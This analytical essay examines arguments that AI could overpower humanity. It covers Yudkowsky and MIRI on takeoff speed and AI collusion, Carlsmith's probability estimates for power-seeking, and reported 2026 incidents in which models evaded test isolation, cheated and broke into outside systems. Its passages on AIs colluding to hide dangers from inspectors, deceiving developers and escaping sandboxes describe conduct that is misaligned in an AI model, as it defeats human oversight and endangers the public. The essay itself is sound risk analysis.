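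Yudkowsky grants the AI so much power partly out of engineering caution. He calls absolute power a conservative assumption for anyone designing a friendly AI, because a design that would hurt people if given unlimited power is a bad design whether or not the system ever gets that power. This is sensible, just as it is sensible to design a bridge for heavier lorries than will ever cross it. But the assumption is not evidence of how much power an AI will have, so it cannot help to show that law and markets would actually fail.

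A review of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) on the Bayesian Investor blog called some of Yudkowsky's claims about speed implausible but said his argument requires only that a first-mover advantage be important. That is too generous, because the first company to sell a new kind of phone also has an important advantage, but it still has to pay taxes. The argument requires an advantage large enough to beat everyone else combined, and speed is the main reason Yudkowsky gives for expecting one.

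### Can one project outgrow the world economy?

Later in 2008 Yudkowsky debated the point with Robin Hanson, the economist whose picture of a competitive digital economy Bostrom later used. Both expected AI to bring very rapid growth, but they disagreed about *locality*, meaning whether the growth would stay inside one project or spread through the economy. Hanson expected it to spread, because companies sell what they make, buy improvements from one another and copy whatever they cannot buy, so an innovator keeps only part of the gain. He titled one of his contributions "Shared AI Wins". Yudkowsky thought the most valuable improvements would be changes to how the AI itself thought. The AI could use these at once, but a competitor with a differently built system might get little from them.

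It matters who is right, because markets and rivals can restrain the leading project only if gains spread. In that case, the project still needs its suppliers and customers, and its competitors stay strong enough to resist it.

Whether a fast-growing project overtakes the rest of the world also depends on how much its ideas leak. In an invented example, a project starts with a millionth of the world's output and doubles its own output every month. If everyone else keeps doubling every twenty years, the project overtakes them in about 20 months. If enough of its ideas leak for everyone else to double every two months, it takes about 40 months. If everything leaks, the whole world doubles every month and the project's share stays at a millionth.

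Five years later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to restate the dispute so that evidence could settle it. The key quantity is the return on *cognitive reinvestment*, which is how much further an AI improves when it uses its improved abilities to improve itself again. He introduces it by analogy with *k* from nuclear physics, the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron in a pile of uranium. The reaction grows if *k* is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1.

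For an AI, *k* is the ratio of each improvement to the one before. For example, an AI with an ability of 100 on some arbitrary scale might first improve itself by 10 points. If *k* is 0.5, the next two improvements are 5 and 2.5 points, and if *k* is 1.5, they are 15 and 22.5 points.

| Ability after | k = 0.5 (levels off) | k = 1.5 (compounds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 110 | 110 |
| 2 rounds | 115 | 125 |
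| 3 rounds | 117.5 | 147.5 |
| 5 rounds | 119.4 | 231.9 |
| 10 rounds | 119.98 | 1,233 |

The AI in the left-hand column improves itself for ever and never reaches 120.

Yudkowsky describes three positions in these terms. One is an *intelligence fizzle*, in which *k* is below 1. Many problems in computer science need exponentially more computing power for each steady gain, so an AI that does an amount of work *w* may get back only the logarithm of *w*. With base-10 logarithms, 100 units of work yield 2 units of improvement. Adding those 2 gives 102 units of work, which yield 2.009, and another round makes almost no further difference. Millions of machines as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann would then achieve only slightly more than one such machine, and probably nobody would pay to build them.

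In an *intelligence combustion*, a view Yudkowsky tentatively attributes to Hanson, *k* is a little above 1, as it seems to have been for the world economy during many decades of steady growth. No single AI matters much compared with seven billion people, so AI improves mainly through the work of the whole economy. The economy's doubling time might fall to between a month and a year, which would be violently disruptive but would give people some chance to react. Yudkowsky himself expects an *intelligence explosion*, in which the first AI with good enough returns rewrites its software, buys or steals far more hardware, and can soon design proteins and then nanotechnology.

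Yudkowsky draws part of his evidence against the fizzle from human evolution. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so large gains in intelligence apparently did not become drastically harder to find. People have also never been able to use the gains from farming or science to give themselves bigger brains or faster neurons, as an AI could. Yudkowsky admits that his summary of the fossil record is "incredibly oversimplified".

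Even a full version would mainly concern whether intelligence can keep growing, not where the growth would happen. The world as a whole can have a *k* above 1 while every company in it has a *k* below 1, because each would stall without the chips and ideas it gets from the others. The LessWrong forum post *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* accepts that self-improvement gives an AI a compounding advantage, which rivals might not notice at first, but argues that the speed of this process alone does not imply a single dominant agent.

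Markets offer some evidence for Hanson. Investment returns compound, as an AI's self-improvements might, yet the investor with the best returns has not ended up owning everything. Yudkowsky can answer that no investor could rewrite their own brain. Neither observation settles what would happen with an AI that could rewrite itself.

The physics also bears on how much time outsiders would have to intervene, although Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy. In the first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006. The neutron count doubled every two minutes, and the physicists shut the pile down after 28 minutes. They had that much time only because 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerged late, from the decay of other atoms. With the same *k* and no delay, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI's growth might also have slow parts, such as building chip factories.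 The explosion Yudkowsky describes avoids them by relying on better software and existing computers, so limiting how many of those computers an AI can get would be very useful.

An intelligent agent, unlike a pile of uranium, might push the control rods back out. Yudkowsky notes that, depending on its goals, its abilities and "the surrounding society", an AI might find it worthwhile to steal poorly defended computers. Here he treats law as a deterrent that the AI weighs against the gain, much as criminals do in economists' models of crime. This account is more careful than the 2008 chapter's, and more hopeful, because people can choose how well to defend their computers.

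### Why several superintelligences might leave people out

If Hanson is right about locality, there will be several powerful AIs at once. In *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list from 2022 of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence will kill everyone, Yudkowsky rejects the hope that these AIs would keep people safe by restraining one another.

In item 34, Yudkowsky imagines a world with humanity and twenty superintelligences that have different goals. He thinks the natural outcome is that the superintelligences cooperate with one another but not with people. He says humans cannot take part in their coordination arrangements because humans cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code.

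Item 35 applies this to a tempting safety measure, having one AI check another's work. In his example, an AI that secretly wants paperclips inspects a nanotechnology design by an AI that secretly wants staples, and is supposed to report any danger. The designer could commit itself to sharing half the universe with any inspector that approves the design, without knowing what the inspector wants. If the inspector can verify the commitment, it does better by hiding the danger and approving a design that will kill the humans.

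People who strike such bargains need contracts and courts because they cannot read one another's minds. Two programs that can read each other's code might not need them, because each can check that the other will keep its side of the bargain and cooperate only if it will. Yudkowsky offers a cruder version for readers who distrust this kind of decision theory. The designer hides the code for a third superintelligence inside the design, and any sufficiently clever inspector can see that this third AI will divide the universe between the other two. The third AI then enforces the deal, as a court would.

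The argument depends on four premises:

1. The AIs can predict one another, by reading or reasoning about code.
2. They can commit themselves in a way the others can verify.
3. Humans can neither check these commitments nor make equally credible ones.
4. Each AI expects more from a deal that excludes people than from siding with them.

Premise 1 is a strong claim about systems that now consist of billions of numbers. *AGI Ruin* calls these numbers inscrutable to people and the thinking inside them utterly alien. A superintelligence might read them far better than we can, but an AI does not automatically see a competitor's numbers, which companies have good commercial reasons to guard. Yudkowsky allows for this by saying that the AIs could reason about probability distributions over each other's code, so an educated guess might be enough.

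How good a guess they need depends on the stakes, which connects premises 2 and 4. Suppose the inspector values half the universe at 50 and its reward for honest checking at 1, and gets nothing if it takes the bribe and the designer cheats. It should take the bribe if it thinks the designer has more than a 2 percent chance of keeping its word. But if the inspector's goals are easy to satisfy, and half the universe is worth only 1.2 to it, the chance has to be above 83 percent. Raising the reward for honesty also raises the chance required. So the case for collusion is strong for AIs with limitless ambitions and much weaker for AIs with modest ones, and item 35 assumes that both AIs have limitless ambitions.

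*Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), another Bayesian Investor post, doubts that the AIs would quickly come to act as if they had a single set of goals. It argues that people will probably design or select AIs in ways that give little weight to skills like merging goals, so the process could take a hard-to-predict amount of time. Meanwhile, humans might have enough bargaining power to get some of their own values included in the merged goals. But the author is "quite nervous" because this is difficult to analyse.

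The same post discusses an objection from the Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit, that AIs with one shared goal would repeat the failures of Soviet central planning. It replies that a group with a single aim can still contain parts that hold competing views of the world and try competing strategies. This seems right, since large companies set rival teams to work on the same problem without splitting into separate firms, so inefficiency is not much of an obstacle to collusion. The Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* argues more hopefully that civilisation is already a kind of superintelligence which increasingly favours voluntary cooperation, and that people should extend this cooperation to AIs. That would help only if the AIs had reasons to include us, and according to premises 3 and 4 they would not.

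Premise 3 looks weakest if one of the twenty AIs is aligned with humans. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper comparing worlds with one superintelligence and worlds with many, poses a choice between a single AI with a ten percent chance of being aligned and a large population of AIs, ten percent of which are aligned. It argues for the population, because people would then have advocates who could understand the code and negotiate for them. If each of twenty AIs has an independent ten percent chance of being aligned, the probability that at least one is aligned is 88 percent.

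That figure depends heavily on the assumption that whether one AI is aligned is independent of whether the others are. Companies use similar training methods and data, and often run many copies of one model, so the same mistake could misalign all twenty. If the outcomes were perfectly correlated, the chance of having any advocate would fall back to ten percent. An advocate would also need enough power to make the others bargain with it, as Bostrom might point out. Still, the proposal exposes a gap in item 34, which rests on the unstated assumption that none of the twenty cares about people.

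Item 35's claim that playing AIs off against each other stops working also applies only to AIs advanced enough to coordinate in this way. People might still be able to use weaker AIs to watch for ones that can. Whether that would protect anyone for long depends, again, on how quickly AI improves.

### A company, a disease and no opposition

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, tells a story of how AI might cause human extinction. A company called Galvanic trains an AI called Sable, which reasons in a form that its makers cannot easily read. Sable gets copies of itself out of the company's control, acquires money and computers, and finds people to act for it, many of whom do not know that they are working for an AI. Later it spreads an engineered virus that causes cancer. People then give AI ever more computing power to search for treatments, and come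 to depend on Sable. Eventually Sable has machines that can do everything it needed people for.

The institutions in this story are active throughout, but they work on the wrong problem. Companies compete to build and use better AI, while governments fight the disease rather than its source. No other AI becomes strong enough to resist Sable, and nobody with the power to shut it down realises in time that they should. As with Bostrom's story, the details are not meant as a forecast, so this one is just as hard to test.

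*The Problem*, an essay by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), covers much of the same ground and makes the general argument more clearly. It compares a superintelligence to, at the very least, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed and do two hundred years of research every week. MIRI expects such a nation to beat us for the same reason a modern army would beat one from the eleventh century. The superintelligence would also have no reason to fight fairly. It could make itself undetectable or indispensable and prepare many attacks at once, and only one would need to succeed.

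MIRI admits that thinking ten thousand times faster would not make invention ten thousand times faster, because experiments take time. It argues that fast thinkers would run fewer experiments, as designers of space probes do, and would favour tiny machines or microbes, which can be grown and tested quickly. This is reasonable, but MIRI does not estimate how much faster invention would be. It also does not show whether two hundred years of thought with almost no new data would produce a decisive weapon or many untested theories.

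Unlike *Superintelligence*, *The Problem* argues against a market check. Some people hope that a superintelligence would keep humans around because of comparative advantage, the principle that both sides can gain from trade even when one is worse at everything. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary still gains by hiring one, because typing takes time away from surgery. MIRI answers that the principle does not hold when one side gains more by overpowering the other than by trading. Once people had cars, they stopped "trading" with horses and turned surplus horses into glue.

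The economics here is sound. Suppose a family lives on an acre of land and can sell an AI ten thousand dollars' worth of work a year, but the AI could earn a million from computers on the same acre. The family keeps its land because taking it would be illegal, or would start a fight the AI might lose, not because of trade. So the answer shows that trade alone wouldn't protect people, but it doesn't address law or force. MIRI addresses those separately by saying that the AI would be strong enough to win.

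That in turn assumes a large gap between the AI and everyone else. Critics of *The Problem* objected that it relies on very fast progress without arguing enough for it. If AIs roughly as able as human professionals exist for several years before much stronger ones, the earlier AIs can inspect the stronger systems, defend computers and do safety research. One critic thought a three-year window would make a takeover about a third as likely.

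In reply, Yudkowsky compares AI to a dragon that someone is raising in a city. He argues that lessons from the harmless baby have to work the first time on an adult that could burn down the city, whether the dragon takes ten years to grow or there are a hundred dragons with a hundred owners. He is right that slow growth doesn't remove the moment when a mistake becomes fatal. But the critics made the narrower point that lessons from smaller dragons might well carry over, and that the city would have more time and better tools. The comparison cannot refute that, because it doesn't establish how similar the last stage is to the one before.

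### Why the remedy is a treaty

MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 percent if governments do not respond aggressively. They want an effective worldwide ban on developing superintelligence until there is a scientific consensus that people can build it safely. As a first step they want an *off switch*, which would have governments track specialised AI chips, confine advanced AI work to a few monitored sites, and agree in advance who can order a shutdown. The book proposes international monitoring of anyone with more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024, and a ban on research that makes AI more efficient, since better methods could make a small stock of chips dangerous.

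This is a large change. *AGI Ruin* said in 2022 that people could not simply decide not to build such an AI, because the chips were everywhere and the algorithms kept improving. Yudkowsky's alternative in 2008 was to build a friendly superintelligence, but he no longer expects any team to get one right the first time. That leaves a halt, which he had called impossible, though it looks less so than it did in 2008 because of the need for specialised chips.

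*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, an essay that Yudkowsky published in April 2026, argues that partial measures would fail. If Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, tried to close the company's AI research, Google would replace him. If a government ruined one AI company, the others would buy its share of the chips, because customers already want more than the chip maker Nvidia can produce. If a country banned data centres, the work could move abroad, and a superintelligence in Iceland could kill people anywhere. Shutting down 5 percent of AI research would only delay everyone's death a little, rather than save 5 percent of the victims.

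The essay therefore argues that particular checks on the makers each fail, mostly because competitors fill any gap that a cautious person or country leaves. In this account, markets add to the danger. *AGI Ruin* likewise argues in item 26 that if DeepMind refuses to run a dangerous system, Facebook's researchers will destroy the world two years later. MIRI adds that AI will become more expensive to switch off as more of the economy comes to rely on it. Yudkowsky has told the *New York Times* that some of Anthropic's employees are better than the rest of the field and that OpenAI's management is worse, but, as The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* reports, he thinks the law should treat them all the same way.

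Under the treaty Yudkowsky proposes, governments would collect the chips in a limited number of data centres and allow their use only under international supervision. If North Korea stole chips and built a secret data centre, the great powers would warn it and, if it refused to stop, destroy the building with conventional weapons. He contrasts this with vigilante violence, which he condemns and considers useless. Lawful force comes from a known source under rules that people can learn, so they can avoid it by obeying those rules.

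This confidence in law is consistent with the view that no court could restrain a superintelligence. The treaty would apply to companies and governments, which can be located and have something to lose, and it would take effect before the AI exists. Airstrikes can destroy a data centre where a dangerous system is still in training, but they would be little use against a system that had already copied itself around the world. In the 2008 chapter's terms, enforcement also makes a unanimous plan closer to a majoritarian one, since the great powers would not need every country to agree if they could compel the rest.

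Yudkowsky's plan requires unusually effective law. His main precedent is the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which the United States and the Soviet Union both supported while they were enemies, and which did not need a world dictatorship. He claims only that this effort greatly slowed the spread, and North Korea, the country in his own example, still got the bomb. His plan would have to prevent every such failure, because by his argument the world would not survive even one superintelligence built in secret.

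The ban might also have to last a long time, since MIRI says that making superintelligence safe could take several generations of researchers. If the chance of a fatal breach were 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one in fifty years would be about 40 percent. The precedent is better evidence that governments can keep a dangerous technology scarce than that they can keep everyone from having it for decades. Large data centres may be easier to find than small weapons programmes, because they use huge amounts of electricity and need chips from very few suppliers. But they would be less of a giveaway if researchers found ways to train strong systems on less hardware, which is why the book proposes restricting the research too.

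*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a MIRI report, considers alternatives to the halt. In one, the United States builds advanced AI itself and uses it to control AI development everywhere. In another, governments regulate lightly, much as they do today. In a third, countries hold each other back by threatening sabotage. MIRI judges that all of these seem to carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe, unlike the off switch and halt. Someone who thinks alignment is more tractable than MIRI does could accept the whole argument about competition and still prefer a milder regime, such as licences with strict tests. MIRI rules this out because it thinks no test can show that a superintelligence is safe.

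### Where reviewers look for the missing step

Reviewers of the book have mostly disputed how much it proves. Chilson (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, complains that it supports an extraordinary claim with a chain of thought experiments. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, regards the case as still open. Chilson's demand for evidence is fair as applied to the AI's strength, though direct evidence of a superintelligence defeating a government would come too late to be useful.

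*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* cites Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that found serious security holes in every operating system and web browser. Yudkowsky says that Mythos could theoretically have taken down the American power grid, which people would have dismissed as fantasy in 2024. This is indirect evidence for the takeover story, and it makes the hacking part much easier to believe. The same skill would also help defenders who got such a model first.

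*If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in the online magazine The Argument, identifies three premises that the book defends at length: a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to, it would almost certainly want something that destroys us as a side effect, and all existing plans to prevent this will fail.

On this reading, the step from misalignment to disempowerment is split between two premises. The first rules out effective resistance from courts, customers and rival AIs, because an AI that *could* destroy humanity is by definition one that they cannot stop. The third covers companies' safety plans and national regulation. A reader could therefore accept everything the book says about bad goals and poor safety plans and still argue that external checks would stop the AI. The only answer to that reader is the claim about overwhelming ability, so the speed of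 progress matters as much to the argument in 2025 as it did in 2008.

### How the writings treat each check

The table uses the four categories from the beginning (argued, assumed, folded in, not mentioned).

| Check | 2008 chapter | 2013 paper | *AGI Ruin* | 2025–26 writings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law on the makers | Argues that it fails if there is a first mover | Outside its subject | Argues briefly that it fails | Argue that it fails unless worldwide |
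| Law on the AI | Folds it into speed and power | Treats it as a cost the AI may evade | Folds it into superior ability | Fold it into superior ability |
| Markets | Folds them into nanotechnology | Argues that one project may outgrow them | Barely mentions them | Argue against trade; otherwise fold them in |
| Rival AIs | Argues that a first mover defeats them | Argues that one AI may leave them behind | Argues that they would collude | Mostly fold them into superior ability |

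Yudkowsky covers rival AIs more fully than law or markets. He has one argument that applies if a single project gets far ahead and another that applies if none does, so a critic has to answer both. The second argument, about collusion among AIs, is more original, but it covers only AIs that are advanced enough to trust each other's code and that all lack any concern for people.

Yudkowsky came to rely on only one check, which is law that binds the makers of AI. He argues in detail against weaker versions of it, and his case is mostly persuasive if a single defector really can kill everyone. After 2013 he never argues separately about whether law could restrain the AI itself, or whether banks might freeze its accounts or companies might refuse its orders. He also says almost nothing in these writings about liability and insurance, which might make AI companies more careful without any treaty.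 He would presumably say that no insurer can price the end of the world and no court would be left to award damages. That is a good answer for the final catastrophe, but smaller accidents along the way could still cost a company enough to slow it down.

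## Carlsmith's report: checks as premises with probabilities

Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that the checks will fail mainly because one AI will get far ahead of everyone else. Carlsmith does not assume this, so he has to estimate how likely courts, customers and rival AIs are to fail as checks. He does so by giving a probability to each of six premises, although none is about a check alone.

### Six premises and their product

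*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* is about what Carlsmith calls *APS systems*. An APS system has advanced capabilities, meaning that it beats the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. It also makes and carries out plans, and has enough strategic awareness to predict what it would gain from power over people. Unlike Bostrom's superintelligence, it need not be better than people at nearly everything.

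All the premises are about the years up to 2070, and each probability assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
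| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, with large effects (say, over $1 trillion of damage in total) | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith defines an *existential catastrophe* as an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures humanity could realistically have.

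Carlsmith warns against putting much weight on the numbers. When he tries low and high estimates for the premises, the result ranges from about 1 to about 40 percent, and his central estimate varies between 1 and 10 percent, depending partly on his mood. He would add a point or two for scenarios that don't quite fit the premises. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10 percent, without giving new figures for the separate premises. The table is therefore a better guide to how he reasoned in 2021 than to the size of the risk, and other people have assigned very different probabilities to the same premises.

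### Where the checks enter the numbers

Checks matter most to premises 4 and 5. Carlsmith gives premise 4 a 35 percent chance of being false, partly because he expects weaker systems to misbehave first and prompt a response. He also thinks the systems may be too limited to do that much damage, and that market pressure, regulation and self-interest push people to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. Premise 5 depends on what he calls *correction*, in which people notice that an AI is seeking power in unintended ways and stop it from getting or keeping that power.

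If premises 4 and 5 were both certain, the total would be 65% × 80% × 40% × 95%, or about 20 percent. Carlsmith's doubts about them therefore lower his estimate by roughly three quarters. If premise 5 were half as likely, at 20 percent, the total would be about 2.6 percent. The 2022 revision put the total at 10 percent. Raising premises 4 and 5 to about 71 percent each would produce that figure, but doubling premise 3 would too, so the revision does not show that he had lost confidence in institutions.

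These sums only roughly measure what the checks contribute. Premises 4 and 5 could be false for other reasons, such as the AIs having modest or short-term aims. The sums also leave out the effect of checks on premise 3. Carlsmith counts a system as aligned in practice if it does not seek power in unintended ways in the situations it actually meets. This includes an AI that would steal if it could, but never does because it expects people to catch it. Good enforcement therefore makes premise 3 less likely. Fear of lawsuits does too, because it makes a doubtful system less attractive to deploy. But premise 3 is mostly about how hard the technical problem is.

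A reader who trusts institutions more than Carlsmith does cannot simply lower every probability, because the premises depend on one another. Premise 5 applies only to worlds that have already suffered enormous damage, which suggests that their institutions are weak. Suppose strong and weak institutions are equally likely, and the damage occurs in 40 percent of worlds with strong ones and 90 percent of worlds with weak ones. The average is 65 percent, Carlsmith's figure for premise 4. But only 31 percent of the damaged worlds have strong institutions. Confidence in law and markets should therefore mostly lower premise 4. A reader with a lot of that confidence could still agree with Carlsmith that the outlook would be dire once the damage had occurred.

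In an appendix, he shortens the argument to three premises with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, which still multiply to about 5 percent. But the last premise now covers everything from deployment to catastrophe, so the reader can no longer see how much of his hope comes from preventing the damage and how much from containing it.

### Contractors, cleaning robots and drug companies

Carlsmith discusses law as a check on the AI itself when he considers how people might control an AI's circumstances. They can limit its *options*, for example by giving it a computer with no internet connection. They can also change its *incentives*, so that it could still misbehave but would be worse off for trying. His example is Bob, a contractor who wants money for himself. Hiring Bob is safe enough because the employer pays him for the work and keeps him away from the company bank account, and because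 social and legal pressures discourage him from stealing.

However, Bob's abilities matter a lot. If he were a better hacker, he might get into the account without anyone knowing. If he were better at avoiding detection, the law would deter him less. Suppose an AI would gain 10 from a theft if it went undetected and lose 30 if it were caught. It does better by staying honest as long as the chance of detection is above 25 percent. An upgrade that cuts that chance from 40 to 20 percent would make theft the better choice, even if the AI's goals and the law stayed the same.

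Carlsmith concludes that security, monitoring and enforcement have to keep pace with the most capable systems, and that people could use other AIs to help. This improves on Bostrom's remark that sanctions presuppose a balance of power, because it allows for enforcement that is partly effective and that people can strengthen. Carlsmith does not estimate whether these measures would keep pace.

Carlsmith gives more space to checks on the makers. He first notes that a technology that is hard to make safe need not hurt many people, because people may decline to use it. If engineers could not build planes that reliably stayed in the air, few people would fly. If cleaning robots killed cats, we should expect companies to struggle to sell them and few cats to die. Failures are also expensive for whoever causes them. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost the company about $20 billion directly, and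 tens of billions more in cancelled orders.

A company that suspects its system is dangerous has several reasons not to deploy it. The product may not sell, and the company may face lawsuits, new regulation and damage to its reputation. Its managers may fear for themselves and their families, and some will care about everyone else.

Carlsmith also concedes that competition need not overwhelm these pressures. Drug companies gain a good deal by being first to market, yet they have not generally raced to the bottom on safety. He suggests that market forces, regulation and legal liability may have raised the minimum standard of safety. Yudkowsky, by contrast, thinks competitors will undo almost any partial measure.

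Carlsmith discusses the drug example only briefly and does not ask which of the three mechanisms mattered most. Part of the answer is surely that regulators require trials before a drug goes on sale. Trials are informative because a drug can't behave well during the trial in order to reach the market, as an APS system might.

### Why someone might deploy a dangerous system anyway

One of Carlsmith's main reasons for doubt is that most of the harm would fall on other people, which economists call an *externality*. Suppose a company worth $100 billion expects to earn $5 billion from a system that has a 1 percent chance of doing $2 trillion of damage. The expected harm to the world is $20 billion. But the company can lose at most the $100 billion it is worth, so its expected loss is at most $1 billion, and it expects to profit by going ahead. Even a perfect liability system would not change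 that decision unless the law also made the company buy insurance or pass a test beforehand.

Carlsmith admits that the comparison with pollution is imperfect, because a bad enough AI disaster would also kill the managers who caused it. Still, any single deployment may add only a little to the risk, and people have often risked their lives for money, glory or their country.

The risk also grows with the number of developers. If fifty developers each had an independent 2 percent chance of releasing a dangerous system, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 64 percent. Some developers will be overconfident, and some will work in places where the usual laws and market pressures are weak. Those who spend less on safety may also improve their systems faster, which puts pressure on the others.

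Safer methods may cost more or produce a less capable AI. Carlsmith calls this disadvantage an *alignment tax*, and it affects those defending against a rogue AI as well as those selling AI. A government that used only well-tested AIs to hunt for a rogue one might be using AIs a generation older than the one it was hunting.

The temptation to deploy AI could be very strong. Carlsmith imagines that scientists breed chimpanzees much cleverer than people, keep them in a laboratory and reward them with food. The chimps can design vaccines and win elections for whoever consults them, but they would seize power if it got them more food. It would be hard to leave them locked up during a pandemic, and politicians who refused their advice would lose to rivals who took it.

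Finally, the AI might deceive its makers, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. Carlsmith is less sure of this than Bostrom. He calls it a fairly specific behaviour, which requires the AI to care enough about the future and to fool people who will probably be looking for deception. But he thinks even an honest AI could pass every test and seek power later, in a situation nobody had thought to test.

These are all reasons why checks *could* fail. Carlsmith says that similar pressures exist in many industries, and that how much harm they cause is an empirical question. His case would be stronger if it compared AI with several regulated industries and showed which of them AI resembles. He mentions pharmaceuticals on one side and climate change on the other, and his probabilities fall somewhere in between.

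### Disempowerment without a single winner

Carlsmith distinguishes several things people mean by a dramatic takeoff: very rapid progress, progress much faster than past trends suggested, one group getting far ahead, AI speeding up AI research until progress becomes explosive, and one system repeatedly improving itself. One can happen without the others, since progress could be rapid while several companies kept pace with one another. He thinks each would affect the danger, but his argument does not assume any of them.

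Carlsmith's argument doesn't require a single AI to win, because his premise 5 is about what humans lose. Chimpanzees have no say in what happens to the world, even though no one person or country rules it. In the same way, many AIs could compete with one another while people lost all their influence. He thinks the human position would be tenuous if basically all of the most capable systems were seeking power in unintended ways and driving most scientific and economic growth.

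This leads him to take the opposition an AI would face more seriously than Bostrom or Yudkowsky does. He says an AI's success depends on the strength of that opposition as well as its own ability, and that the world will have much better defences by then than it had in 2021. Those defences would probably include other AIs, some of them aligned. A misaligned AI might also have to contend with other misaligned AIs, or it might cooperate with them.

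Carlsmith adds that an AI can be better than human without being able to do anything it likes. Beating the best individual scientists is different from beating the best organisations with the best technology of their time. An AI that wanted more computing power would have to buy, steal or make it, and a modern chip factory costs billions of dollars. Its success at hacking would depend on the defences it met. Secret research might need laboratories that somebody would notice. He calls the step from seeking power to getting it "non-trivial", which is close to saying that the argument needs a premise about what might stop the AI.

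With this approach, Carlsmith loses Bostrom's reason for discounting rivals, which was that they would be too far behind. He relies instead on the possibility that nearly all the leading AIs share the same flaw. That could happen if every company used similar training methods, but it is a demanding condition. It would be false if a third of the most capable systems were reliably on the human side, and he does not estimate how likely that is.

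He briefly considers a settlement in which people share power with AIs they can no longer remove. He doubts it would last, because AIs with long-term goals would still have reason and opportunities to gain more power.

### What an accident might change

Some corrections would be easy. A laboratory that noticed its AI had tried to open a Bitcoin wallet could shut the system down. It would be much harder to remove an AI that had already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers.

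Accidents could also lead to wider changes, which Carlsmith calls *corrective feedback loops*. Companies might recall products, legislatures might pass laws, and governments might sign treaties or ban certain systems. He gives some encouraging precedents. Nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power, probably by more than they should have. Nuclear weapons have spread less than he would have predicted in 1950, and people have largely refrained from human cloning. He thinks such responses, along with better alignment methods, could well be enough to prevent catastrophe.

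These checks would work less well if AI improved very quickly, because people would have less time to learn from each failure. Even if progress were slow, the checks could fail if nobody had found a safe method that was also competitive. Some misaligned AIs might also behave well for years after deployment, then turn against people once other AIs had caused enough disorder in society.

Much therefore depends on what Carlsmith calls *warning shots*, cases where a weaker AI seeks power in unintended ways and people correct it before it does great harm. He gives three reasons not to rely on them:

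- People may recognise the problem without being able to solve it. If developers penalise an AI for lying, it may learn only to avoid the lies they would detect.
- Warning shots may become rarer as AIs become more capable, even if they are no safer, because a more capable AI is better at predicting what people will catch. Developers may take the quiet for success.
- Some developers may carry on regardless, because they think the risk is small or want the profit.

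Climate change is his main precedent for the last of these. The first calculations of the greenhouse effect date from 1896, and senior officials began to pay attention in the late 1960s. Scientists were approaching a consensus in the 1980s, but the problem was still getting worse when he wrote.

The emissions example suggests a weaker reaction to harm from AI than the nuclear examples do. A reactor accident has a date, a place and an obvious culprit, whereas emissions come from nearly everyone and do their harm later. Carlsmith notes that harm from AI might be more immediate and easier to trace than harm from emissions. If so, an AI that broke into a bank would provoke a reaction similar to that after a reactor accident. A gradual transfer of economic control to AIs might provoke as little reaction as emissions did for decades.

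### The 2026 escapes from test environments

In July 2026 two AI companies disclosed incidents that resemble Carlsmith's warning shots. He had already discussed "unintentional deployment", in which an AI breaks out of a training environment and gains influence before anyone has decided to release it.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the more serious case. During an internal cybersecurity test, the company's models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Many of them were trying to cheat on the test. The models also shared information in ways OpenAI had not allowed, although some refused to take part.

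OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", and it mostly fits Carlsmith's use of the term. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and sought access and credentials that might help the whole group, much as instrumental convergence would predict. But there is no sign that they were seeking lasting power over people. They were trying to pass a test, and the damage was tiny compared with what premise 4 describes.

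OpenAI corrected the problem, but slowly. One of its teams noticed some of the behaviour in late May. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on July 5 did not know what it meant, so they fixed what they could see and the tests resumed. By July 11 the models were inside Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, four days before OpenAI worked out that its models were responsible.

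OpenAI then locked away the main model involved and paused some of its training. The company's largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI also began to require automated monitoring of the models' written reasoning in a much wider range of training and tests. It already had such monitors but had not used them on this test. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This supports Carlsmith's hope that people can use AI to watch AI, though the company extended the monitoring only after the accident.

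Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a milder case. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs, and it found three incidents in which its Claude models had entered outside organisations' systems. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the first day of the review. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. It considers this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and says that none of the models deliberately tried to escape.

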